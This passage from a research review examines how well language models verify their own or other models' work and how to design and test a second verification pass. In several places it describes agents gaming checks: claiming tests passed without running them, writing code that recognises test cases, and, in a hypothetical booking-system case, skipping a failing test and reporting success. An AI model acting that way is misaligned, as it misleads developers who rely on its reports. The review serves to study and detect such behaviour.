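These shares leave out the problems that stayed right throughout, so they are not the chance that a second attempt will turn a right answer wrong. If 60 of 100 problems stay right throughout, a spoiled share of 15% means 6 of the other 40. The model therefore lost 6 of the 66 answers it had right at first, or about 9%.

Kang and colleagues found that continuing to reason after a first answer gave every model a small gain, including Qwen3-8B, while Jiang and colleagues found that it spoiled more answers than it repaired. Kang and colleagues count every restatement of an answer and average over some much easier problems, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study supports relying on later reflection to repair a wrong first answer.

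Both also start counting only once the model has an answer, so they miss errors it corrects partway through its first solution. Jiang and colleagues tested this stage by inserting a hint that something was wrong and checking whether Qwen3-8B corrected an error from early in its reasoning. During its first solution, it corrected the error 67% of the time. In later solutions, it corrected the error only about 5% of the time, refused to do so 31% of the time, and changed the wording but kept the faulty logic 64% of the time.

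The error is also farther back when the reasoning is longer, so commitment to an answer may not be the only cause. But the result fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models recover well from errors planted in unfinished work, and Khullar and colleagues' finding that models overrate their own finished patches. Self-correction seems useful mainly before the model has settled on an answer.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) comes closest to a more optimistic result. The researchers stopped a small reasoning model about every thousand tokens and made it answer immediately, 100 times at each point. In runs that ended in success, the chance of a right answer generally rose as the reasoning went on, with occasional reversals. But we would expect a rise in runs chosen because they succeeded, so this doesn't tell us how often more reasoning corrects a run that has gone wrong.

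Instructions to reflect can also produce very little reflection. In a pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), models had to fill in a form on consistency, assumptions and direction during their reasoning. They mostly wrote stock phrases such as "No contradictions with earlier steps." Filling in the form changed the answer in one of 60 runs with a Qwen model, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of 60 with a Llama model. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) found that GPT-4o accepted its first answer to more than 85% of medical questions without reflecting further.

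### When the world answers back

A tool loop differs from all these experiments because each step can add information the model didn't write. For example, a failing test is evidence against a patch, however confident the reasoning behind it was.

*CRITIC* (Gou et al., 2023) presents a general method for self-correction. A model drafts an answer, checks it with a search engine or by running code, writes a critique based on the results, and revises the draft, all in one context. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the tools and had the model criticise its answer without them, which suggests that the evidence from the tools mattered more than the extra reasoning.

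*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) offers a more recent version for school mathematics, in which the evidence comes from executing the model's own reasoning. In one problem, someone gets 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The right answer is $18, but the model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, doubled the result and answered $82. Each calculation is correct, so checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal the error.

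Hegde's program turns this reasoning into a formula, changes one number in the question, and uses the formula to calculate a new answer. With eggs at $5, the formula gives $205. The program then puts the changed question to the model, which answers $450. Because this answer doesn't match the model's stated method, the program rejects the original solution. The test doesn't use the correct answer to the changed question, which is $45.

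Two thirds of the wrong solutions in the study contained no false equation, and this probe caught many wrong solutions that an internal check had missed. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all solutions tested. But the probe rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions, because the weak model often got the changed question wrong. Hegde used only LLaMA-2-7B, which solved 28% of the problems on the first attempt, so a current model might do much better.

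Even an accurate flag doesn't guarantee a better final answer. Let *R* be the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs and *D* the share of right answers that it damages. If a fraction *p* of the flagged answers are wrong, a retry gains *pR* and loses (1 − *p*)*D* per flag, so it raises accuracy only when

*p* > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

The fraction *p* is the verifier's precision. If a retry repairs 12% of wrong answers and damages 30% of right ones, at least 72% of the flagged answers must actually be wrong for retrying to fix more answers than it breaks. If a retry repairs 60% and damages 10%, the threshold falls to 15%. Hegde measured a repair rate of 12.3%, at which even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have corrected only about 66 of 1,319 questions.

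Once a fault is found, an agent that has kept its reasoning history knows which fixes it has already tried. It may therefore repair the fault faster than an agent starting fresh, even if the fresh agent was more likely to find it. Hegde did not test this, and most of the weak model's wrong solutions had no correct beginning to build on.

### Faults that only the history shows

The benefits of history described so far are for doing the work rather than checking it. The strongest argument for letting a verifier inherit the history is that some faults leave no trace in the artifact. For example, the analyst might have asked the assistant to remove patients' names before sending the table to an outside service. If the assistant sent the table first and removed the names afterwards, the final file would look the same. An agent might also report that all tests pass without running them, or forget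 that the analyst agreed four messages earlier to count emergency visits separately.

Suppose two agents submit identical patches with identical reports saying they ran the tests, but only one of them did. A verifier that receives only the patch and the report has the same context in both cases, so it will flag the true report as often as the false one (d′ = 0), however capable the model is. The verifier could run the tests to see whether they pass now, but that wouldn't show whether the agent had run them.

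The verifier needs a record of what happened to catch such faults, but it can be a different model working in a new session, with the messages, commands and results supplied as a log. That log would show the missing test run and the forgotten agreement. The agent's work would also appear in a user turn, where Khullar and colleagues found hardly any leniency.

A log helps less with faults of intent. Suppose an agent writes code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. The patch may look merely clumsy, while the reasoning shows explicitly that the aim is to get past the tests. Yet a separate verifier often can't read that reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic return it encrypted, Anthropic with a readable summary, while DeepSeek returns it in plain text. The model that wrote the reasoning may therefore be the only one that can read it, and even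 that model can't do so on a later turn if the service discards reasoning at the end of each turn.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a model to report on its own behavior. After answering, the model produces a confession on request, in the same context, stating how well it complied with the letter and spirit of its instructions. During training, the reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost nothing by admitting that it had cheated.

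A version of GPT-5 trained in this way was tested in situations where models may make up facts, ignore instructions, scheme or exploit a flaw in the grading. When the model had lied or left out a shortcoming in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

This shows that a model can report usefully on its conduct from inside the conversation, which suggests that an inherited context doesn't always produce excuses. Khullar and colleagues mention confessions as a kind of monitoring whose format implies that the model is judging its own work, so the same leniency could affect confessions. The training is meant to counter that leniency, so a developer who asks an ordinary model to confess shouldn't expect the same candour.

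A confession also covers fewer kinds of faults than a verification pass. A model can report that it skipped the tests because its history shows it didn't run them, but it can't report an error it hasn't recognized. For example, the assistant that matched rows by patient number would truthfully report no known faults and repeat its count of 312 duplicates.

### A patch with a skipped test

The two kinds of context can work together. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's booking program crashes when it exports appointments for a patient with no phone number. The developer asks a coding agent to fix this and adds that every line of the exported file must keep its eight columns because another system reads it.

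The agent first suspects the database. It prints one of the affected records, sees that the empty phone number arrives correctly and rules out the database. It opens the export code and finds a function that fails on empty values. It writes a test for a patient without a phone number, confirms that the test crashes, and changes the code to leave out any empty field.

The new test passes, but one of the 40 older tests now fails. That test exports a patient with no email address and expects eight columns, but the new code produces seven. The agent reasons that the test describes the old behaviour, marks it to be skipped and runs everything again. This time 40 tests pass and 1 is skipped, and the agent reports that it has fixed the crash.

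The history helped the agent until the test failed. The agent didn't go back to the database, and it knew why it had written the new test. Its mistake was explaining away the only evidence against its patch. A verifier that continued the conversation would read that explanation just before giving its verdict.

The developer instead opens a new session and gives the verifier the original request, the diff (the lines the patch changed) and the test output, but none of the agent's reasoning. The verifier sees that the patch drops empty fields, that the request requires eight columns, and that the agent switched off a test about columns. It turns the test back on, runs it and reports the failure, which the developer can check in a few seconds.

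Without the agent's reasoning history, the verifier may also spend a few calls ruling out the database again. If the developer had passed on only their first message and mentioned the eight columns in a later one, the skipped test would be the verifier's only clue about the columns. The test output doesn't show whether the agent changed the code after its last test run, so the verifier has to run all the tests itself.

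The developer then returns the failing test to the agent's original session. The agent still has the relevant code and its earlier findings in context, along with a new result that contradicts its explanation. It replaces the missing field with a blank one, and all 41 tests pass.

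## Which errors survive a fresh context?

A new session removes the transcript, but the verifier is still the same model, with the same knowledge gaps and reading habits. Suppose the hospital's table has a column for how each stay ended, and code 4 means "transferred" in this hospital but "died" in a more widely used scheme. The assistant reports that 60 patients died on one ward. A fresh verifier that knows only the common scheme will count the same 60 rows and confirm the finding, because the error came from a gap in the model's knowledge and not from the earlier conversation.

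### When two reviews miss the same errors

Suppose a document contains 100 errors and two reviews each find 60 of them. If the second review's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 60% of the 40 errors the first missed, which adds 24 and leaves 16. If their misses are correlated, the second review might catch only 20% of those 40, which adds 8 and leaves 32. We therefore can't predict how much a second review will add from its detection rate alone.

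The fresh Claude sessions in Song's experiments tended to miss the same errors. The second and third runs of the artifact-only review found 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors. If the runs had been independent, about 7 errors would have been found by both and 59 by at least one. We can calculate from the figures in Song's cross-model study that 21 were found by both and 45 by at least one.

The best pair of Claude runs together found 64 errors, or 42.7%. This pair includes the first run, which found an unusually high 56 errors by itself. If the two reviews were independent, we would expect them to find 49% to 53% of the errors based on their actual totals, depending on which run was the partner. Even two independent reviews with the average recall of 27.1% should find 1 − (1 − 0.271)², or about 47%.

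Uneven difficulty alone could produce such a gap. Suppose each review has a 50% chance of finding each error in the easier half and a 4% chance of finding each error in the harder half. A single review then finds 27% of the errors on average, and two reviews find 75% of the easier half and about 8% of the harder half, or 41% overall. If every error had a 27% chance of being found, two reviews would find 47%. The total is lower here, even though the reviews are independent for each particular error, because both find mostly the easier errors. More runs of Claude can't show whether the harder errors would be hard for any reader or only for Claude.

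### The model's own mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested directly whether models are still more likely to accept their own errors in a fresh context. Six open models that read both images and text answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in new contexts and without being told which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for how often each verifier accepted errors in general and how easily each model's errors passed with any verifier. For all six verifiers, the odds of accepting an error were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was their own. A verifier that accepted half of comparable errors from other models would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

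Self-attribution bias from the assistant turn can't explain this, because the verifier saw no transcript. A more likely explanation is that the model misread the image the same way twice. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the error or made a compatible one in 79% of the cases they had got wrong. This blind re-derivation would therefore have caught only about 21% of the wrong answers, compared with 29% for ordinary verification in a fresh context.

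These models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and medical images are unusually hard for them. In a comparison of five models, wrong answers passed verification 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how well larger models would check code or text.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a theoretical preprint, shows that if a verifier accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers, its approval can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/*f*. Jin and colleagues' verifiers accepted 71% of wrong answers, so their approval could multiply the odds by at most 1.4, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 58%. Treating five approvals as independent evidence could raise the estimate from 50% to 85%, but if the verifier misreads the image in the same way every time, five approvals provide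 no more evidence than one.

### Checking by a different model

If a verifier misses errors because it resembles the proposer, a different model should do better. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models judge answers on nine benchmarks. The answers came from the model itself, from other models in its family, and from models in other families. The verifier saw only the problem and the answer.

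Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers its verifier accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points. This approximates how much accuracy would improve if a developer sampled answers until the verifier accepted one.

Verification helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other model families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves, possibly because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Verification helped more with mathematics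 and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

The averages probably exaggerate the advantage of using another family. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can gain at most 10 points from checking itself, while the other families include weaker models with more room to improve. A strong model's few errors also tend to be on hard questions that any verifier might get wrong. Jin and colleagues adjusted for this second problem and still found that models favoured their own errors, though only in small models.

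### Different companies, similar errors

Even when the verifier comes from another company, its errors are correlated with the first model's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger collection, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models with no company or architecture in common.

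Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the marking model counted as correct. Having an outside model re-derive an answer without seeing the original has the same weakness.

Errors that models share also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

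Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, written ρ, was 0.56. For *n* judges, the equivalent number of independent judges is

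effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This gives 1.4 for the three models, which measures how much independent information the judges supply, not the accuracy of their majority vote. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 between pairs of models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between the Gemini models.

Small open models made more errors, but different ones. Adding five of them to the six stronger models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a vote among all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

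Some of the correlation between strong models may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong on a few items, accurate judges will all disagree with it on those items, which will then make up a large part of their recorded errors. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels hardly affected the correlation, but they report this for a group of weaker models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

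Shared difficulty is another possible cause. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and together they were equivalent to only about two independent judges. To measure difficulty, Kohli grouped the items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them. On the main dataset, this measure explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. But items that people find easy may still be hard for models, so difficulty could also account for some of the rest.

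Other studies find more difference between models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three frontier models shared on average 16% of their errors when checking research tasks and 21% when checking coding tasks. Differences in strictness may explain some of this low overlap, since GPT-5.4 was particularly strict on the coding tasks. A strict verifier's errors are mostly false alarms and a lenient one's are mostly misses, so the two will share few errors even if they differ only in strictness.

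In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), selecting answers by agreement among several models worked better than having a single model judge its own candidates on all seven benchmarks tested. This is evidence that other models add useful information, but the panel also had more votes than the single judge, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Claude twice, or Claude and GPT-5.4

Song tested outside models on the 30 artifacts from his original four-condition experiment. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them with and without the original request, which brought the total to ten conditions and 900 sessions. With only the artifact, the reviewers scored:

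| Reviewer in a new session | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

None of the outside reviewers' F1 scores differed significantly from Claude's, whether or not they had the request. With only 30 artifacts, the experiment could have missed a real difference of several points.

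Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In their first runs, Claude found 56 of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. The best pair of Claude reviews found 42.7%, a significant difference of 14 points (adjusted *p* = 0.006). This comparison uses the best pair of each kind. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%, and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. Even the best mixed pair found fewer than the 96 errors that two independent reviews with the same totals would find.

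Song expresses the overlap as the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number that either found. It was 41.2% (35 of 85) for one pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 runs. Between sessions of Claude, it averaged 52.2% over artifacts and runs. Averaged in the same way, the overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46.1%, although GPT-5.4 also had the original request in those runs.

Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts where all the sessions succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not significant (adjusted *p* = 0.18). GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude by itself, so replacing one of two Claude reviews with one from GPT-5.4 could raise the total even if using a different model had no benefit in itself. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect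 of using a better one.

Having both models also review artifacts written by GPT-5.4 would help separate these explanations. If each model found more errors in the other's work than in its own, the difference between the models would matter in its own right. If GPT-5.4 found more in both sets, its greater ability would be the simpler explanation. GPT-5.4 also ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its reports mentions the answer file, but it may still have had access to it.

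Planted errors may also hide the main benefit of using a different model. A mistake caused by one of Claude's false beliefs would be harder for another Claude session to find, and GPT-5.4 might have a larger advantage there.

Song also looked for the effect in an older benchmark, using published judgements of real mistakes made by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Replacing the second same-model review with one by Claude 3 Opus raised detection by 0.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 2.2). These were yes-or-no judgements by models from early 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well current models complement each other in open-ended reviews.

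Outside models also raised false alarms of their own. Of their 1,995 false reports, 187 reflected gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge, according to a keyword count that nobody checked. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature in the artifact didn't exist. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the Claude and GPT-5.4 pair raised the detection rate for planted errors by only 1.3 percentage points, to 58.0%.

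### Errors that need a source

The first version of Song's *Cross-Context Review* contained errors that several fresh sessions had missed. One session wrote the draft, and a new one found 15 errors in it, including two serious contradictions between the abstract and the results, but did not flag any names in the bibliography. A later session, assigned to check the references, found wrong author names in 7 of the 15 entries, with invented co-authors in three and wrong initials in four. It also found that three works cited in the text were missing from the bibliography.

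Both reviewers worked in fresh contexts, so a fresh context alone was not enough to find the invented names. Song suggests that models seldom question citations because they can't verify them without outside tools. He doesn't report whether the model had such tools in the successful session. It may have recognised some of the wrong names from memory once it had a reason to look at them.

Even the reference check missed a false claim about a source's contents. The first version credited Tsui with finding that the blind spot grew from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks became more complex. Song later compared every citation with its source and found that neither figure was in Tsui's paper. A reader who remembers a well-known paper may notice a wrong author, but an invented percentage looks much like a real one. Further reviews by Claude or any other model would have been unreliable here without access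 to Tsui's paper.

Sometimes errors come from the source the models are given. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers had separately written the same missile-defence program, this time using coding agents from several companies. They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A fresh verifier given the same specification might misread it in the same way, and then someone has to ask the specification's author what it means.

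Taking the majority output of three different programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Human programmers also made correlated errors in the original experiment, so the problem is not limited to language models.

A more specific question can help even when there is no new source. Jin and colleagues looked at cases where a model had accepted an answer but gave a different one when it couldn't see the first. They had the model identify the smallest visible difference between the two answers, such as which side of the body a finding was on. A new session then examined the same image for that detail without seeing either answer. Across all the answers the verifiers had accepted, this overturned 23.9% of the wrong ones and 12.1% of the right ones, a modest improvement.

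To check the 60 reported deaths on the ward, the verifier needs to know what code 4 means in this hospital. With only the table, it would have to rely on the coding scheme it remembers, but with the hospital's code list it could see that the patients had been transferred.

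## How can one set up a second pass and test whether it helps?

Setting up a second pass means choosing what the verifier receives (the hospital's code list, for instance), what to withhold from it, which tools it can run, what it must return and who acts on the result. Even sensible choices don't guarantee that the second pass helps, so it is worth testing on work already known to be right or wrong.

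### What goes into the new session

The verifier needs the artifact, the original request with any later changes, the acceptance criteria, and raw evidence such as the table or the output of a test run. It should not receive the proposer's reasoning or claims of success. For example, it should see the test output rather than the claim "All tests pass", because the output shows which tests ran and which ones the agent skipped.

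In *Models should verify each other*, from a 2026 course at the University of Texas at Austin, one model, called the builder, writes a change and a different model reviews it. The reviewer gets an instruction with the acceptance criteria, a recorded diff and read-only access to the project, but not the builder's diagnosis of the bug. The reviewer needs the recorded diff because the project files may change during the review.

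UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, from the same course, advises passing on original files instead of summaries, because summaries tend to lose source links, qualifications and open questions first. Neither set of slides includes measurements of how well its advice works.

A new session may also contain more than its builder intended. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a custom sub-agent in Claude Code doesn't see the main conversation but does load the project's instruction file and a summary of recent changes to the code. If the proposer has saved its conclusions in that file, the verifier will read them.

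### Which tools and what kind of answer

A verifier with tools can test a claim instead of judging whether it sounds right, but it shouldn't be able to change the work it checks. The example reviewer in OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, is read-only for this reason. However, permissions that a user sets during the main session override the reviewer's defaults, so a reviewer configured as read-only may still be able to write. Tests also often need to create files, so giving the verifier a disposable copy of the project can be more practical.

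The proposer shouldn't be able to weaken the check either. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends writing a test that reproduces the bug before fixing it, then blocking edits to test files during the fix. This would have stopped the agent in the booking example from skipping the test about columns.

The verifier should return a verdict, the evidence for it and the location of any fault. It also needs the option to answer "cannot tell", because a verifier without the code list could otherwise only guess what code 4 means. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a protocol for research in economic theory, points out that a verifier that fails to break a claim has not certified it. A missing answer shouldn't count as approval either. When Codex runs a batch of audits, it marks an item as an error if the sub-agent exits without reporting a result.

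The instruction should also define what counts as a fault. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some, even in sound work, and advises asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

In the UT Austin protocol, the reviewer numbers its findings and the builder must answer each one exactly once, by fixing the problem, pushing back, investigating or acknowledging a minor point. For example, if the reviewer reports that no test covers two customers with the same user number, the builder can push back by citing an existing test that does, and the reviewer checks that test in the next round. After three rounds, any remaining dispute goes to a person, and reaching the limit doesn't count as approval.

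### A prompt for one finding

For the hospital table, a complete prompt could read:

> Check one finding about a data file. The finding may be right or wrong.
>
> The request was: "Each row of visits.csv is one hospital visit. Tell me about any problems in the data before I analyse it."
>
> The finding is: "visits.csv contains 312 duplicate records." The file flagged_rows.csv lists the 312 rows.
>
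> The finding is right if each of those rows repeats a visit that another row already records.
>
> You have copies of both files and can run Python on them. Before you count anything, write down which columns you will use to decide whether two rows record the same visit, and why.
>
> Reply in English with these fields:
>
> - Verdict: RIGHT, WRONG or CANNOT TELL.
> - Rule: how you decided whether two rows record the same visit.
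> - Evidence: the code you ran and its output.
> - Location: if the verdict is WRONG, the row numbers that show the mistake.
> - Missing information: if the verdict is CANNOT TELL, what would settle the question.
>
> Answer RIGHT only if your own count supports it. If the files don't settle the question, or you haven't finished after 20 tool calls, answer CANNOT TELL. Do not report other problems in the data or suggest a correction.

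The prompt's opening doesn't tell the verifier to expect a mistake, because doing so can lose more good findings than it saves. The verifier must give evidence for approvals as well as rejections.

The prompt omits how the assistant matched the rows, although a verifier might guess the method from the list. For a stricter check, the analyst could use blind re-derivation and leave out both the number and the list.

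### Comparing two arrangements

A developer can test whether a verification prompt works better in a new session by running it on the same findings in a new session and in one that inherits the conversation. The findings should come from the model under test during its ordinary work, because a fixed set of other models' work can hide the model's leniency toward its own. Someone should establish which findings are right before any verifier judges them, and the set should contain a known proportion of right and wrong findings.

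The model retains nothing between requests, so a program can save each conversation when the model reports its finding and run two checks from that point, one that continues the conversation and one that starts a new session. The program should log exactly what it sends each time.

Only the context should differ. Several other differences weakened Song's published comparison, but a developer can control them in advance:

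- Language: both verifiers receive the check in the same language, with an instruction about which language to reply in. The developer counts the replies that ignore it.
- Information: the new session includes the request and every file or tool result the verifier needs to judge the finding. Otherwise, the test may only measure the effect of missing facts.
- Output: both verifiers fill in the same fields, and whoever scores unclear answers doesn't know which arrangement produced them. The developer also decides beforehand whether "cannot tell" counts as a flag. It should if a person would then look into the finding.
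- Calls: both get the same number of model calls, the same limit on tool calls and the same reasoning setting. If the fresh arrangement takes a majority of three verdicts, so does the inherited one.

A third arrangement, which gives a new session the whole transcript as a log in the user's message, can help explain any difference. If this verifier does as well as one without the transcript, and both do better than the one that continues the conversation, the likely cause is the position of the work in the assistant turn. If it does as badly as the one that continues the conversation, the content of the history is the more likely cause.

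Testing whether a skeptical instruction helps requires a separate comparison, with and without the instruction but with the same context. Alternating between arrangements is also safer than finishing one before starting the other, because a change in the service or the script could otherwise affect only one of them.

### Two hundred known errors

Suppose the test set has 200 wrong findings and 200 right ones. The fresh verifier flags 110 of the wrong findings and the inherited verifier flags 90. Whether chance could explain this ten-percentage-point gap depends on how many of the wrong findings both verifiers flagged.

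| | Found by both | Only by fresh | Only by inherited | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More overlap | 70 | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Less overlap | 40 | 70 | 50 | 40 |

McNemar's test uses only the errors that one verifier found and the other missed. If *b* is the number found only by the fresh verifier and *c* the number found only by the inherited one,

McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

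If the two arrangements were equally good, each of these errors would be equally likely to fall on either side. With a split of 40 to 20, the statistic is 400/60, or 6.7, the *p*-value is about 0.01, and the 95% interval for the gap is 2.5 to 17.5 points. With a split of 70 to 50, the statistic is 400/120, or 3.3, the *p*-value is about 0.07, and the interval is −0.6 to 20.6 points.

If the verifiers found errors independently, we would expect about 50 errors to be found by both (0.55 × 0.45 × 200). Runs of the same model usually overlap more than that because they tend to miss the same errors, so the first case is more realistic, and a paired test will usually be more sensitive than one that only compares the two totals.

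The developer also has to compare false alarms on the 200 right findings. Suppose the fresh verifier flags 30 of them and the inherited verifier flags 20. The fresh verifier then has a detection rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, while the inherited verifier has rates of 45% and 10%. Discrimination (d′) is 1.16 for both, so the fresh verifier found significantly more errors only because it was stricter.

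The share of justified flags will also be lower than in this test if fewer than half of the findings in daily use are wrong.

### Why more runs are not more items

Verdicts can change from run to run, so each verifier should judge every finding several times. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a verifier whose agreement score (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement) ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across runs with identical prompts. A developer who ran two prompts once each could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

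Repeated runs don't add new findings, however. Suppose the developer has only 40 wrong findings and runs each verifier on them five times, and, as an extreme case, the verdicts never change. The fresh verifier finds 22 errors and the inherited one 18, with 8 found only by the fresh verifier and 4 only by the inherited one. If the developer counts every run as a separate item, there seem to be 200 errors, of which the fresh verifier detects 110 and the inherited one 90, with 40 detected only by the fresh verifier and 20 only by the inherited one. McNemar's statistic is again 6.7.

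But the verifiers disagree on only 12 distinct findings, and the other 48 disagreements are copies of those. The 12 split 8 to 4, which gives a statistic of 1.3 and a *p* of about 0.25. The exact version of the test, which is better for such small counts, gives a *p* of 0.39.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. Data noise comes from having one set of items instead of another, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different outputs for the same item. With *N* items and *K* runs of each, the uncertainty in the measured gap is

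variance = (data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*

More runs shrink only the second term, but they can still help a great deal, because Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when comparing two models on the same questions. On the 164 tasks of HumanEval, the difference between two models typically had to be about 11 points to be significant. Pairing the questions reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang measured whether answers were correct, so the gain may differ for verdicts.

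The developer should therefore average the runs for each finding, then compare those averages across findings, much as Song's revised analysis did for whole artifacts. Several errors in one document shouldn't automatically count as independent either, since something about the document may make all of them easier or harder to find.

### When a correct flag leads to a bad repair

In Hegde's experiment with LLaMA-2-7B, a detector checked school mathematics solutions for signs of error, such as false equations and unused numbers. It flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, and 473 of those (87.6%) were wrong. The model then tried each flagged question again.

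The retries fixed 58 wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the 67 right answers that had been flagged, so the number of right answers rose only from 367 to 375. At those rates, the retries could help only if at least 85.9% of the flagged answers were wrong, and the detector barely exceeded that. Hegde also tried four other, more careful ways of using the retries, such as choosing between the old and new answers. The best reached 382 right answers, but none of the five methods was significantly better than keeping the first answers (the lowest *p* was 0.091).

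The flags did contain some information. On a separate set of 400 questions, retrying the flagged answers raised accuracy by 4.8 points, while retrying the same number of randomly chosen answers lowered it by 2.7. A developer can use a random group like this to see whether a gain comes from the verifier or just from retrying.

A correct verdict that an answer is wrong can still lead to a bad repair because the verdict doesn't include how to fix the answer. Hegde gave the retries a diagnosis of the type of mistake, but the diagnosis was right only 59% of the time on the test questions. On the training questions, where it was nearly always right, retries repaired 18.5% of wrong answers with the diagnosis and 15.1% without it. Only about 16% of the wrong solutions had a correct beginning to keep, so most retries were new attempts at a question the model had just failed.

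A stronger model can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a verifier correctly rejects the 312 duplicates but returns only the word "WRONG". The assistant might then match rows by name, which would combine different patients who share a name, or it might drop the finding even though the table contains nine real duplicates. Giving the assistant the rows and the evidence improves its chance of a correct repair, but the new answer still needs checking. The developer should also count how many answers are right after the repairs, not just how many errors the verifier found.

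Holding back flagged work can be safer than trying to repair it. In an experiment in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier checked an agent's completed retail tasks and rejected 83 of 137 invalid results and 16 of 92 correct ones. The agent completed about as many tasks correctly with the verifier (40.2%) as without it (37.9%). But false passes, in which the agent claimed success and its invalid result went through, fell from 58.3% to 21.0% of tasks, almost entirely because of the rejections.

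UT Austin's slides suggest using a second agent when its chance of independently finding an error, multiplied by the cost of a missed error, exceeds the cost of the review. This rule leaves out false alarms and bad repairs, which cancelled most of the gain in Hegde's experiment.

### Signs that the second pass is failing

A developer can detect a verifier that approves everything by mixing known errors into the findings it checks and measuring how many it catches. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected) for one model verifying answers to a set of mathematics problems. Model verifiers often lean towards acceptance in this way, though not all do.

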